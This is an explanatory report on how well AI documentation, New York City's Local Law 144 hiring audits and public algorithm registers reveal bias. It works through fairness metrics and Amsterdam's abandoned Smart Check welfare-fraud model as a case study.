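An employer choosing a model to screen CVs can't infer much about bias from a documentation score of 80%. Tests of fairness and bias count for only 3 points out of 100, compared with 4 for the description of the model's architecture, so a company could score 97% without publishing anything about bias. The weights also affect which gaps look serious. Mamirov and colleagues report that the largest loss was for deception, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points. If none of the 50 had published anything about bias, they would have lost only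 150.

One test that can earn the 3 points is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers from a model. A good BBQ result is weak evidence that a model is unbiased in hiring, since Karvonen and Marks found that even tests with simple hiring prompts can miss bias that appears when the prompts are realistic.

Scores like these measure how much developers disclose, not whether it is accurate. This also applies to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose May 2024 edition relied on information from developers. Mamirov and colleagues used only public documents, which is closer to what a regulator or customer can see, but a false statement could still earn full marks.

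### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law prohibits employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain what a summary must contain. For a tool that selects candidates, it gives the share selected in each category of sex and race or ethnicity, and in combinations of them. For a tool that only scores candidates, it gives the share in each group who score above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio:

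impact ratio = group's rate / highest group's rate

In their example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule of thumb. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as the employer published the figure. Other discrimination laws would still apply.

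The ratio measures only demographic parity, and the audits don't have to cover age or disability.

For scoring tools, the median is often the wrong cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are scored, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, 15 men and five women, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues say the audits' main faults include measures that don't match how employers use the tools, unclear pooling of data, and questionable use of test data in place of data from real applicants.

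Missing data can be just as misleading. Suppose that in the example with the ratio of 0.8, another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced ten of them. If those ten were men and the other 30 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.56. If the ten were women and the other 30 were men, women would have done better than men, whose ratio would be 0.85. Those are the extremes, but readers couldn't tell the range from the published 0.8. After allowing for applicants whose sex or race was unknown, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could be in breach of the four-fifths rule.

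### Finding an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (4.6%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3.3%) had posted notices to candidates. According to Gerchick and colleagues, those audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. These ratios are not good evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because employers with embarrassing results have an obvious reason not to publish them.

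Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had an audit, while more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. That software doesn't always include a tool the law covers, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

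Outsiders can't easily count violations. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the final law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and that employers have broad discretion to decide whether theirs do. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

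Even the audits that exist are hard to use. New York has no central collection of them, and Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers or auditors replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody can tell whether a tool has improved unless someone saved the old version. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their figures against it. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, which describes its research with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents.

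According to PYMNTS, complaints drive enforcement. A candidate who doesn't know that a tool rejected her, or that an audit should exist, is unlikely to complain about a missing audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The law firm briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's enforcement agency had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according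 to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that Local Law 144 still led some employers to stop using automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether candidates benefited depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter who reads CVs without software may be more or less biased than the software was, and the law doesn't require anyone to check.

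### Public registers

Governments can require their own departments to publish records, which avoids the problem of commercial secrecy, but they often rely on those departments to disclose what they use. A 2026 state audit criticised New York City for depending on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list included a record number of tools. The list could still be missing important ones.

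UK public bodies describe their algorithmic tools on a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. While the form was still a pilot, a House of Lords committee examining technology in the justice system said it was "virtually impossible" to find out where and how such tools were being used. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reports that the committee wanted the records to be mandatory and to cover more. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee later called for better compliance with the standard, according to *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, a post by Glitch, a charity that gave evidence to that committee.

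By September 2026, people still often didn't know that AI was being used in ways that affected them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of the UK Parliament. Witnesses described harms that included the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee's proposals, summarised in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), include a duty on organisations to state when and how they use any AI system with a significant impact on people. That would help a prisoner or benefit claimant discover that a system exists, but they would also need its results by group to find out whether it is biased.

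The Dutch government runs a public Algorithm Register with standard fields, including one for impact assessments. The register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* lists a face-comparison tool that the city uses to catch people who register with a lookalike's documents. The city classes the tool as "impactful", but the impact assessment field reads "not filled in". Differences between ethnic groups are an obvious thing to check in face comparison, but readers can't tell whether the city did an assessment without recording it or didn't do one.

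### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam also tried to build a readable model for detecting faulty welfare applications, and documented it far better than most organisations do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures.

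When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city started designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

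Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to a scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", an additive model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode.

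The training data were weaker than the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice that had affected whom the city investigated and what it concluded. The city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labeled as deserving it, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

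### Choosing what to call fair

The city decided to compare the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated several other measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
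| **Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's measure)** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged other nationals about 30% more often than Dutch nationals. The difference is 70% in the third row, which would matter more to an applicant who has done nothing wrong and corresponds to equal opportunity if not being flagged is the favourable decision. The last row shows a difference in the other direction, since a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. A record that contained only one of these rows would be accurate, but depending on the row, readers could conclude that the bias was moderate, severe or against the Dutch.

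### Testing before the pilot

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, although nationality was not an input. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

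The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which is unusual. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western nationalities. They did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, which the model had learned through other inputs.

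After the correction, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished on the city's measure. The difference between men and women remained because the city hadn't tried to correct it. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened that gap. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

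Some outsiders thought the city should stop at this point or earlier. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, called on it to end the project. The council argued that the model was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal results for groups such as migrant women.

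The council's members had seen the list of inputs, and they argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs. This is one of the few documented cases where people subject to a model read about how it worked, found something they considered unfair and got it changed.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, the bias ran the other way.

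| What the city tested | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men; people with non-Dutch and especially non-Western nationalities |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men; hardly any difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (22% more often than men); Dutch nationals |

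The investigation also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often in the pilot.

Accounts of how well the model worked disagree. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. According to a summary of the official evaluation on the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. Any claim about which was better is therefore rather weak.

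Part of the problem may have been that the model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, a cut-off that Lighthouse Reports suggests was too low. The cut-off is easy to fix, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance could explain at least the difference between women and men. Suppose the pilot covered 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The relative difference is 22%, but the absolute difference is only 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so "inconclusive" would be the right word. If the rates were twice as high, the same relative difference would be just about significant. At the lower rates, the pilot would have needed around 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing,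 which might have been enough.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city says on its website that it could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". No test on a finite number of people can meet that condition. If the city had decided beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate, it could have worked out how long the pilot needed to be.

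Stopping was still defensible, since the model had no clear benefit to weigh against the risk. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. But stopping returned the first screening to the city's caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

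### What the records contributed

Although Smart Check was readable, only its outcomes by group revealed these biases, and the results before the pilot did not predict those during it. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that you can only really determine discrimination once it has happened. A record of a system's biases written before the system is in use is therefore partly a prediction.

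The city's openness made an outside check possible. It gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran their tests itself and sent back totals for eight demographic groupings, at three stages of the project, with and without the correction. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city. It couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. Lighthouse Reports suggests the method as a template for auditing other public systems.

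The public register documents the system less well. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use and was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city stopped the pilot. It still states what the city believed before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and can pick out suspect applications better than staff can. The entry doesn't mention the pilot's results, so someone who read only the register would think the system was fairer and more accurate than the existing process and wouldn't know why the city abandoned it.

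This record is good by the standards of the surveys. It has an entry for almost every field, names the impact assessments and describes the human checks. A scoring system that counts completed sections would rate it highly and miss the fault, which lies in what happened after the sections were completed.

### Why records fall short

Money is a major reason for gaps in documentation. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation needs staff to test systems, trace data and keep up with new versions, and that companies in a hurry to release a product treat this work as secondary. Disclosing details of the training data may also help competitors. The applicants a system wrongly refuses would benefit most from a table of results by group, but they are not the developer's customers.

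Publishing a disparity can also be legally risky. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.6 gives every rejected candidate in that group a reason to seek legal advice. An employer that decides its tool falls outside Local Law 144 avoids this risk by publishing nothing. As long as the city found only one possible breach where the state found 17, employers were safer not publishing. A law that requires publication therefore needs inspectors who look for missing audits without waiting for a complaint.

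Some organisations lack the data to produce the figures. PYMNTS reports that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender. Amsterdam had ample data on nationality and sex, but it didn't check the results for parents until journalists did.

Responsibility is often split between a developer that could test a system and a deployer that answers for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and are not well placed to identify risks. UK law mostly applies at the point of use, so a developer whose contract shifts the liability has little to gain from looking for bias. The committee wants every organisation in the supply chain to have duties in proportion to its role.

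Poor organisation makes all this worse. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they analysed, and information about use alone appeared under 97 of them. Comparing two models on the same point can therefore take a long search. They also note that developers rarely update the documentation when they update a model. Common headings would be an easy improvement. If each entry had a review deadline, a reviewer would have caught the problem with the Smart Check entry.

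Where a biased system has been corrected or withdrawn, a test of its outcomes has usually prompted the change. Amsterdam dropped its system after its own pilot. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It suspended the system after journalists ran such tests and found bias against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. The maker of the health-cost algorithm confirmed its bias against Black patients only after researchers had found it in a hospital's records. In each case, someone obtained the data, compared the groups and took the result to an organisation that could act on it.
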